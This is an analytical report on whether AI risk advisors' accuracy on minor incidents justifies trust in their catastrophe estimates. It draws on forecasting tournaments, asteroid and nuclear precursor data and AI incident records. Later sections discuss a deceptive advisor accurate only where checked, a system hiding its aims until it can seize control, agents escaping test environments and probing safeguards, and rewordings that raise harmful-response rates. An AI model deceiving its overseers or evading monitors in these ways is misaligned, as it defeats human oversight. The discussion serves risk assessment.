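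Forecasters' skill on ordinary questions can be uncorrelated with their estimates of a rare risk whether or not it makes those estimates more accurate. Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 1%. Weak forecasters say 0.1% or 10%, equally often, and strong ones say 0.5% or 2%, equally often. Skill has carried over here, because the strong forecasters are off by a factor of two and the weak ones by a factor of ten. But both groups' estimates are centred, by ratio, on 1%, so skill has no correlation with the logarithm of the estimate. If the best possible estimate were 0.001%, the same forecasts would still give a correlation of zero, but they would all be far too high, and picking a strong forecaster would hardly help.

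In this example, strong forecasters agree with each other more than weak ones do, which someone could check without knowing the true risk. Such agreement would be weak evidence, though, because reading the same reports can also lead forecasters to agree.

The tournament could also miss a real link between short-run skill and long-run accuracy because its participants were all fairly good forecasters. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, while the gap between the best and worst groups inside the tournament was only 0.18. If short-run skill has a correlation of 0.5 with long-run accuracy among people in general, the correlation falls to about 0.19 in a group whose skill varies only a third as much. A score based on 38 questions is also a poor measure of skill. If only 30% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the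 correlation falls again to about 0.10, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about three times in four, even if the long-run outcomes were known.

Short-run scores also couldn't settle the argument, because the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Their outcomes therefore can't show which side is right about 2100. The same problem may arise with AI advisors that agree about next year's minor incidents but disagree about catastrophe.

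With 169 participants, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the tournament is still evidence against a strong tendency for the more accurate participants to be optimists or pessimists. These scores don't support dismissing either high or low estimates of AI risk on the grounds that good forecasters disagree with them.

More questions will resolve in 2030, and the two groups disagree on some of them. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

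### Why the long-run answers might be worse

Short-run forecasting might teach habits that make long-run forecasts worse. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months and perhaps a bad one for the next few decades. A forecaster who learned the rule from experience may not know where the intuition came from or when to stop trusting it. Sempere also notes that the answer depends on which good forecasters are asked. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

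Forecasters also lose the feedback they get on ordinary questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either side in the tournament. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people looking for evidence that supports their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. That is plausible, but someone who sincerely believed that danger would arrive late and suddenly would also give ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones.

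Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public, the institute found that asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages, with different example probabilities, lowered the typical estimate by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee said superforecasters and experts were probably less affected, but the tournament hadn't tested this. Even if the effect on them were a thousand times smaller, it would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Ordinary questions would hardly reveal this weakness, because few people judge a 40% chance differently when it is described as two in five. A developer can easily check an AI advisor for it by asking the same question in both forms.

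A few long-run forecasts are old enough to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster with time where expertise had given no short-run advantage. This is some of the best evidence that short-run skill can be a sign of long-run skill, at least within one subject.

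According to Sempere, the experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, which "isn't terrible". But the events had low base rates, and if 7% of them happened, someone who always answered "no" would also have scored 0.07. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and AI is not slow-moving.

### Too slow on AI, again and again

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters predicted future scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Their predictions were much too low, and they were too low again in a follow-up for 2023, when AI experts did even worse. In the persuasion tournament the experts did better than the forecasters, so neither group has been consistently more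 accurate.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public most underestimated progress over the 18 months following their forecasts. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table lists some of the wrong forecasts, including Todd's own. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and the time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time.

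| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

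Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd's estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander says that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Todd notes that in September, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

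One miss at 5% proves little by itself. People also remember the breakthroughs that happened and forget the ones that didn't, which is the same selection that made the "extremist" look good in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. A forecast of 30% would have scored about 1.8 higher than 5% on the log score when this question resolved yes, but about 0.3 lower on each similar question that resolved no, so six of those would have cancelled the gain. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem at all.

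However, the misses on benchmarks are harder to explain away, because forecasters made those predictions in several years, the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, and the errors were mostly in the same direction. Todd gives two reasons for the earlier mistakes. First, AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued. Second, Todd hadn't appreciated that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected for both by the end of 2025, and the forecasts became more accurate.

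Although forecasters underestimated the pace of some changes, most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. They seem to have been worse at predicting what AI systems would be able to do than at predicting how soon those abilities would change the economy.

### Forecasting the system before forecasting the harm

An AI advisor judging a new system has to make both kinds of forecast, because the harm depends on what the system can do. Suppose the advisor gives a 5% chance that the new system can break into well-defended networks. It puts the risk of a serious incident at 2% if the system can do this and at 0.01% if it can't. The overall risk is then

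0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%.

If a better-informed forecaster would have given a 50% chance that the system has this ability, the overall risk is about 1%, nine times the advisor's estimate. The advisor made this error even though its judgments about what would follow from each level of ability were perfect.

An advisor's record on minor incidents might not reveal that it underestimates new systems, and could even mislead the developer. A more capable system probably makes fewer clumsy errors, such as refunding the wrong account, so the advisor would predict too many of these errors and look too pessimistic. If the developer responded by lowering all of the advisor's estimates, the estimate for serious attacks, already too low, would get worse.

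The advisor's training may add to the problem, since its training data will contain much more about older AI systems than about the one it is judging. A strong record on elections and interest rates is weak evidence that it can correct for this imbalance. In the simulated worlds, models overestimated rare events, so a developer also can't assume that errors about rare harms will all go in one direction.

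A developer can at least score the advisor's forecasts of a system's abilities separately from its estimates of the risk given those abilities. Before testing begins, it can ask the advisor what the new system will be able to do, then check the answers within weeks. It can also compare these forecasts with a simple extension of recent trends, which the tournament's participants failed to beat. If the advisor keeps guessing too low, the developer can replace its guesses with test results and ask only for the risk given those results. Multiplying every estimate by the size of last year's error would be riskier. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but were too optimistic about carbon capture, so the same correction would have made the carbon-capture forecasts worse.

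## Do minor incidents carry information about catastrophes?

An advisor could judge minor incidents perfectly and learn nothing from them about catastrophes, if the two had nothing to do with each other. How closely they are connected depends on how a catastrophe would come about. There are three main possibilities:

- *A larger version*: an agent that usually exposes one customer's records exposes those of a hundred million people.
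- *A chain*: failures that have each happened separately, such as an escape from a test environment and a missed alarm, happen together.
- *Separate causes*: the catastrophe comes from something that plays no part in minor incidents, such as a system that behaves well until it is able to take control.

### Extending the severity curve

If catastrophes are larger versions of minor incidents, a developer can plot how often harm exceeds each size and extend the curve beyond the worst case on record. A common choice of curve is a *power law*, in which the share of incidents at least x times as severe as some threshold is

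x^(−a).

The exponent a determines how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage grows. Suppose the 50 minor incidents in the running example each did at least $100,000 of damage, and a catastrophe means $1 billion, 10,000 times as much. The last column of the table gives the share of incidents this severe multiplied by the 5% chance of an incident.

| Exponent | Share of incidents that are catastrophes | Risk of catastrophe per deployment |
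|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in a million | 1 in 20 million |

The advisor's estimate of 1 in 10,000 would need an exponent slightly below 0.7.

The developer can estimate the exponent, a, by dividing the number of incidents, n, by the sum of their ln(x) values. The standard error is about a/√n. If the true exponent is 1, 50 incidents give a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 1.28, which corresponds to a share of catastrophes between 1 in 800 and 1 in 130,000. With 500 incidents, the share is between 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 22,000.

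However, this range assumes that the curve continues, and 500 incidents can't confirm this. Only about 39% of such records would contain any incident above 1,000 times the threshold. If the exponent rises to 2 beyond that point, the share of catastrophes is 1 in 100,000. If no system has access to enough money to do damage beyond that point, the share is zero. If 1 incident in 1,000 sets off a further process that always ends in catastrophe, the share is about 1 in 900, although a record of 500 incidents would have a 61% chance of containing no such case. All three shares lie outside the range that sampling error allows, and the record could easily look the same in each case.

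### Even asteroids don't follow one curve

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe asteroid impacts as an exception among existential risks. People have observed thousands of small impacts, and because the system is purely physical, they can extrapolate from these to large ones that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has neither comparable past cases nor a theory that could replace them.

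Asteroids are a favourable case, but extrapolation from small impacts does worse than this suggests. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, convert four records of fireballs in Earth's atmosphere into impact rates for objects over 10 metres across. An object 1 kilometre across has a million times the energy of a 10-metre one with the same speed and density. The last column of the table extends each record's curve that far. (Infrasound is sound too low for people to hear.)

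| Fireball record | Exponent for energy | Impacts over 10 m | Impacts over 1 km, by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, published in 2002 | 0.90 | every 14 years | every 3.4 million years |
| 14 large fireballs, 1994–2024 | 0.90, taken from the 2002 record | every 4.5 years | every 1.1 million years |
| Satellites and infrasound, 2013 | 0.68 | every 3.6 years | every 43,000 years |
| Infrasound, 2009 | 0.60 | every 2 years | every 8,000 years |

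Astronomers can check these figures because telescopes find large asteroids before they hit Earth. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model based on telescope surveys, estimates that about 830 asteroids over 1 kilometre across come near Earth's orbit and that one hits Earth every 570,000 to 660,000 years. The best extrapolation in the table is therefore wrong by a factor of about two, and the worst by a factor of nearly 80.

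One reason is that the number of asteroids does not fall with size at a constant rate. In *NEOMOD 3*, it falls steeply up to about 50 metres and follows a different, curved path above 100 metres. An earlier survey paper, *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011), noted that a straight power law might overstate the number of mid-sized asteroids by up to a factor of three. Another reason is that small and large asteroids come partly from different places. In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, Chow and Brown (2025) trace about 70% of the objects around 10 metres across to one region near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. In the *NEOMOD* model, that region contributes little to the population over 1 kilometre.

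Fireball records and telescope surveys disagree even about objects 10 metres across, a size for which both have data. According to Chow and Brown, fireballs imply an impact every two to three years, while telescope surveys imply one every 20 to 40 years. Chow and Brown looked for signs that a larger body had recently broken up near a planet and produced a burst of small impactors, but found none. Cheng and Scolnic suggest that comets missing from the models explain part of the gap.

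Lunar impacts show that the choice of curve can matter more than sampling error. NASA's cameras record flashes when objects a few centimetres across hit the Moon. Extrapolating to objects 10 metres across with an exponent fitted to those flashes gives an impact about every 8 years. Using the exponent from the 2002 fireball record gives one about every 140 years. Each estimate has a stated uncertainty of less than a factor of two in either direction, but the choice of exponent changes the answer by a factor of 18.

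More data on small events may not settle which curve is right. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) found that a power law fits the energies of 748 fireballs over about three orders of magnitude. A log-normal curve, which eventually falls faster, also fit over much the same range, although a further test favoured the power law. Risk estimates for large asteroids are trustworthy mainly because astronomers can count the asteroids directly. AI developers have no comparable way to count catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

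### From 900 queries to 90,000

Extrapolation has had some success with language models when the harm stays the same and only the number of attempts grows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would respond harmfully to each query in a set, for example by explaining how to make chlorine gas. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has a small probability of getting a harmful response. The researchers then used these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

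The method assumes that the worst query's chance of producing a harmful response rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. To estimate the trend, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest values, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one.

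Of the misuse forecasts that used a sample of 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. Forecasts of the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would match a specific harmful text were typically wrong by a factor of about 20 when made from 1,000 queries.

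These are good results for predicting something that the sample may not contain. But the larger sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the samples, and both contained the same kind of query, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first attempts fail.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a change of wording can matter. They first reduced the number of responses needed to estimate small probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful responses more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the unsafe version gives 50 harmful responses in 500 samples, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to produce each one, the original's estimated probability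 of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many responses for the same accuracy.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of answering harmfully. One rewording raised this to 19%. Estimates from some of the reworded questions predicted the worst cases among the rest, but the researchers split the set at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. A developer that tests one set of phrasings and deploys to people who use another could misestimate the risk by far more than a factor of ten.

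Neither method extrapolates from small harms to large ones. Jones and colleagues' method can help a developer predict how often people will get instructions for making chlorine gas, but not how many people will die as a result.

### How a broken valve becomes a probability

A chain of failures is a different problem, because the developer may have seen each failure but never the full sequence. The nuclear industry has the best-developed method for this. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), US regulators set up a programme to study accident precursors in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives each event a *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone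 wrong.

Analysts treat the observed failure as certain and work out which further failures would have led to core damage. They multiply the probabilities along each such path and add up the paths. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply, and the core will overheat only if both backup generators and an emergency pump fail. If each generator fails 2% of the time and the pump 1%, and the failures are independent, the conditional probability is

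0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 4 in a million.

If one generator was already broken, the probability rises to 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. The loss of power did no harm in either case, but an accident was 50 times as likely in the second.

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives examples. In July 2024, one reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power, and analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at 4 in a million. That October, a relief valve at the same reactor failed to open from the control room (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Final ASP Analysis*, 2025). No emergency had required the valve, so the analysts calculated how much the fault had increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. They assumed it had lasted a year and got an increase of 3 in a million. The usual minimum for a precursor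 is 1 in a million.

Hunter lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten years since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, which shows no significant trend over the decade. Counting precursors alone would miss this, because one serious event can add more risk than dozens of small ones.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

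Analysts can estimate an accident rate, even for a period without accidents, by adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the years of operation. The estimate depends on their model of the plant, so it needs checking against real meltdowns.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, which US regulators published in 1975, estimated the risk of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one. In fact, five reactors have had severe meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. (This leaves out several smaller accidents in which some fuel melted.)

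If all five accidents were independent, the chance of seeing that many at the predicted rate would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Counting those as one leaves three accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. The prediction therefore looks optimistic but isn't clearly refuted. The test is also somewhat unfair, because the study examined American designs and Chernobyl was a Soviet one.

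In the first major precursor report, in 1982, Minarick and Kukielka used American events between 1969 and 1979 to estimate 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. This was at least 30 times the 1975 estimate, but it wasn't an independent prediction, since those events included Three Mile Island.

Precursors had given a more specific warning, though. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water before they realised what was wrong. Nearly the same sequence occurred eighteen months later at Three Mile Island, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake, but didn't realise in time.

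One objection to precursor analysis is that it can only include the paths to catastrophe that analysts have thought of. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's version of this objection, which is that small failures can combine unexpectedly in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Popchanovska and colleagues think AI systems inside an organisation's workflows fit this description, because a wrong output can pass through several automated steps and lead to a decision that is hard to reverse. If so, precursor analysis would tend to underestimate the risk, by an amount that is hard to know.

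### Near misses on the Space Shuttle

People can have the right precursors and still draw the wrong conclusion, as happened with the Space Shuttle. Before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that the higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean losing, on average, one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

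NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Near the end of the programme, its analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of past flights, and got about 1 in 10 for the early ones and 1 in 90 for the last. If the early risk was 1 in 10, the chance of all 24 flights before Challenger succeeding was only about 8%, so either NASA was lucky or its later estimate was a little too pessimistic. In both cases, the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of at least a thousand.

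Minor incidents had already revealed the fault that caused the Challenger accident. On several earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold weather would make this worse, but the flights with damage, taken alone, showed no clear relationship with temperature. The relationship appears when they are compared with the flights without damage. The commission found damage on all four flights whose joints had been at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later calculated from the record before the accident that a launch at 31°F (−1°C), the temperature that morning, had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure.

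NASA's managers had also found the damage reassuring. Gas had once eroded a seal to a depth of one-third of its radius, and they described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design didn't allow for any erosion, so the damage showed that nobody understood how the joint behaved. AI developers could make the same mistake when the last of several safeguards stops an agent. They could cite the event as evidence that the safeguards work, but it also shows that all the earlier ones failed.

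### Fewer injuries, as many deaths

In 1931, H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. This ratio became known as the accident triangle, and many safety managers took it to mean that reducing minor accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check the ratio, because the original records no longer exist. A more basic problem is that a stable ratio wouldn't show that minor and fatal accidents have the same causes. A building site might have 290 hand injuries and ten falls a year, where 1% of falls are fatal and hand injuries never are. If better gloves prevented half the hand injuries, total accidents would drop from 300 to 155, but the expected death rate would still be one every ten years.

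Non-fatal injuries can become less common without a fall in the rate of fatal ones. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of non-fatal injuries and illnesses in private industry fell from 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009 to 2.8 in 2019. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. Some of the fall in non-fatal injuries may be due to less reporting, since an employer can overlook a sprain more easily than a death. That would be another reason not to use minor injuries to judge the risk of fatal ones.

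In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overflowed with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given BP a false picture of the risk of a major accident. Most personal injuries come from incidents such as falls and strains, and preventing those does little to prevent an explosion.

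The triangle is useful in some cases. On the imaginary building site, the ten falls are good evidence about fatal falls. A safety manager needs to count only the minor accidents that could have killed someone.

### What AI incident records can support

Public records of AI incidents are already large. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article, from three databases. These records can show what kinds of failure happen and how organisations say they responded, but they aren't yet good enough for fitting a severity curve or analysing a chain of events.

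Fitting a severity curve requires measuring every harm on a common scale, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, none of which covers all of its entries. They also list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of a model is one incident or many. A fault that costs a million people $100 each could count as one $100 million catastrophe or a million trivial events, and the choice changes the curve's exponent.

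Media coverage distorts the curve too, because journalists report large harms more readily than small ones. Suppose the true exponent is 1, but only 1 in 16 incidents at the threshold gets reported, and the share rises as a power of severity until it reaches 100% at 10,000 times the threshold. The reported incidents will then appear to have an exponent of 0.7. A developer that applied this exponent to its own complete count of minor incidents would overestimate the risk of catastrophe 16-fold.

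The databases also don't record how much people use AI systems, so they can't give an incident rate per deployment. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) draws 346 incidents from one public repository for the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 for the next 20 months. The monthly average rose from about 19 to 84, which could be because AI became more dangerous, more popular or more closely watched.

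Tang and colleagues built a system that suggests which past incidents are relevant to a new product, which is what a developer with no incidents of its own needs to know. A language model rated its suggestions above a simpler system's in 86% of comparisons. This shows only that the suggestions look sensible, because nobody has tested whether the products went on to have the kinds of incident it suggested.

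Developers need reports of near misses to analyse chains of events. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect such reports systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A useful report would list which safeguards failed, which one worked, and what the system could have reached if that one had failed too. News articles seldom include these details, especially when nobody was hurt.

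Near misses would also supply the probabilities that precursor analysis multiplies. Nuclear operators learn how often a generator fails by testing it regularly. Similarly, if a monitoring system missed three of 40 attempts by AI agents to leave their test environments, its estimated miss rate would be 7.5%, although with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. An analyst could then use such probabilities to estimate the chance that an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have led to a disaster.

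Unlike a broken generator at a nuclear plant, however, an AI agent that gets past one safeguard may search for weaknesses in the next. Miss rates may also change with every new model. An estimate that multiplied last year's rates as though they were independent would probably be too low.

The table classifies some possible AI catastrophes by how they might relate to minor incidents. The classification is a judgment, and several of the catastrophes could fit in more than one row.

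| Possible catastrophe | Most plausible relationship | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A huge data leak or financial loss | Larger version | The size of every leak or loss, and how much each system could access |
| Escaped agents shut down a power grid | Chain | Escapes, stolen passwords, missed alarms |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pathogen | Chain, with some separate causes | Successful attempts to get dangerous instructions |
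| A system hides its aims until it can take control | Separate causes | Cases of deliberate deception, if anyone detects them |

For leaks and losses, a severity curve is reasonable up to the limit of what the system can access. A customer-service agent that can refund at most $500 per order has a different curve from one with access to the company's bank account, so a developer that gives its agents more access shouldn't rely on the old curve.

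In the pathogen case, developers can observe one link, how often people get dangerous instructions out of a model, and the methods of Jones and Angell can extrapolate from that record to rarer responses. Whether someone could follow the instructions successfully depends on laboratory skills, materials and policing, and AI incidents provide almost no information about these.

Minor incidents are least useful for judging a system that hides its aims, because it would have a reason to avoid small misbehaviour that might expose it. Its record could look as clean as a safe system's. Mistaken refunds and deleted files would be like hand injuries on the building site, which are a poor guide to the risk of deaths. Catching the system lying about what it had done would be more like seeing a fall, which is a better guide, and a developer should investigate the lie even if it caused no harm.

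## How far should a good record on minor incidents raise trust in a catastrophe estimate?

Suppose an advisor has done well at judging minor incidents across 1,000 deployments, and its developer wants to know how much this supports the advisor's catastrophe estimate. The developer can calculate this with Bayes' theorem. It lists the kinds of advisor it might have and assigns each a *prior*, which is its probability before looking at the record. It then multiplies each prior by the chance that this kind of advisor would have produced the record, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

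### Four kinds of advisor

The priors in this table are only illustrative. The last column assumes that each of the three skilled advisors is 1,000 times as likely as the unskilled one to produce the record.

| Kind of advisor | Prior | After the record |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 50% | 0.1% |
| General skill, at both minor incidents and catastrophes | 20% | 40% |
| Skill at minor incidents only | 25% | 50% |
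| Selective: accurate where someone can check but not elsewhere, by design | 5% | 10% |

The probability of general skill doubles from 20% to 40%, and a longer record can't raise it further. The advisor that answered 2% or 17% would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against one that knew only the base rate after about 240 deployments on average. After all 1,000 deployments the odds would be trillions to one, but general skill would still be at 40%, because all three skilled advisors would have produced the same record. The ceiling is

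0.2 / (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.4.

The formula doesn't include the prior for no skill, so the ceiling depends on how the developer divides the remaining probability among the three kinds of skill. If the developer had given 5% to skill at minor incidents only, and 70% to no skill, the ceiling would be 67%. Someone who wants to trust the advisor more therefore has to argue that skill at minor incidents carries over to catastrophes, since adding deployments won't raise the ceiling.

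The record has also doubled the probability that the advisor is selective, from 5% to 10%. Choosing advisors by their records removes the incompetent ones but not the selective ones.

### Skills that are only correlated

Skill comes in degrees, so the developer could instead ask how strongly skill on minor incidents correlates with skill on catastrophes across advisors. If the correlation is ρ and both skills follow a normal distribution, knowing one skill exactly leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in the other unexplained. The table applies this to an advisor two standard deviations above average on minor incidents, or roughly in the top 2%.

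| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in catastrophe skill that remains | 91% | 51% |
| Expected catastrophe skill, in standard deviations above average | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance of being above average on catastrophes | 74% | 97.5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.3, the record is a sensible way to choose between advisors, but an above-average advisor may still be poor. Suppose the average advisor's catastrophe estimates are off by a factor of 100, and two standard deviations of extra skill reduce that error tenfold. The advisor in the table would then typically be off by a factor of about 50 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 20 at 0.7.

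Nobody has measured how closely skill at forecasting minor incidents correlates with skill at forecasting real catastrophes. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, the best forecasters of ordinary events tended to forecast rare ones well in the city game but badly in the strategy game.

### What 40% trust does to an estimate

Suppose the advisor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, and without the advisor the developer would have assumed 1 in 1,000 (its *fallback*). If the developer gives the advisor a 40% chance of having general skill, and uses the fallback otherwise, the overall risk is

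0.4 × 0.000001 + 0.6 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. More than 99.9% of this comes from the chance that the advisor is wrong. If the advisor had said 1 in a billion, the answer would still be 6 in 10,000. At 40% trust, no reassurance can reduce the fallback by more than 40%. To get the overall risk down to 2 in a million, the developer would need 99.9% trust.

Warnings have a much larger effect. If the same advisor said 10%, the overall risk would be about 4%, which is 40 times the fallback. A partly trusted advisor is therefore more useful for raising alarms than for giving reassurance, although a very surprising alarm might be a reason to trust the advisor less.

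The developer's own fallback estimate now matters more than the advisor's. In the running example, the advisor's estimate was 1 in 10,000 and the threshold was 0.1%. With 40% trust in the advisor, the deployment passes only if the fallback is below about 1 in 625. The developer would probably learn more by working on the fallback than by extending an already long record.

Using the same fallback risk for every untrustworthy advisor may also understate the risk when the advisor is selective. An advisor that wants a dangerous system released has most reason to say "1 in a million" when the danger is real. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 when a selective advisor gives that answer. The overall risk is then about 1.25 in 1,000 before the developer sees the record and 1.5 in 1,000 afterwards. The excellent record slightly raises the estimated risk because it rules out incompetence, which makes deception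 more probable. With these priors, the record raises the estimate whenever the risk given a selective advisor's reassurance is more than five times the fallback.

### How often are careful arguments wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same structure to assess scientific reports on extreme risks. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

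P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report's estimate gives only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is 1 in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

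A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw seems optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

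Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

If an estimate of 30% is flawed, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher. But there is hardly any room below 1 in a billion, so allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate that small. One objection is that the formula would rule out dropping a pencil, since no proof that this is harmless can be perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply wouldn't help a developer whose AI system controls part of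 a power grid, because releasing the system could plausibly be worse than withholding it.

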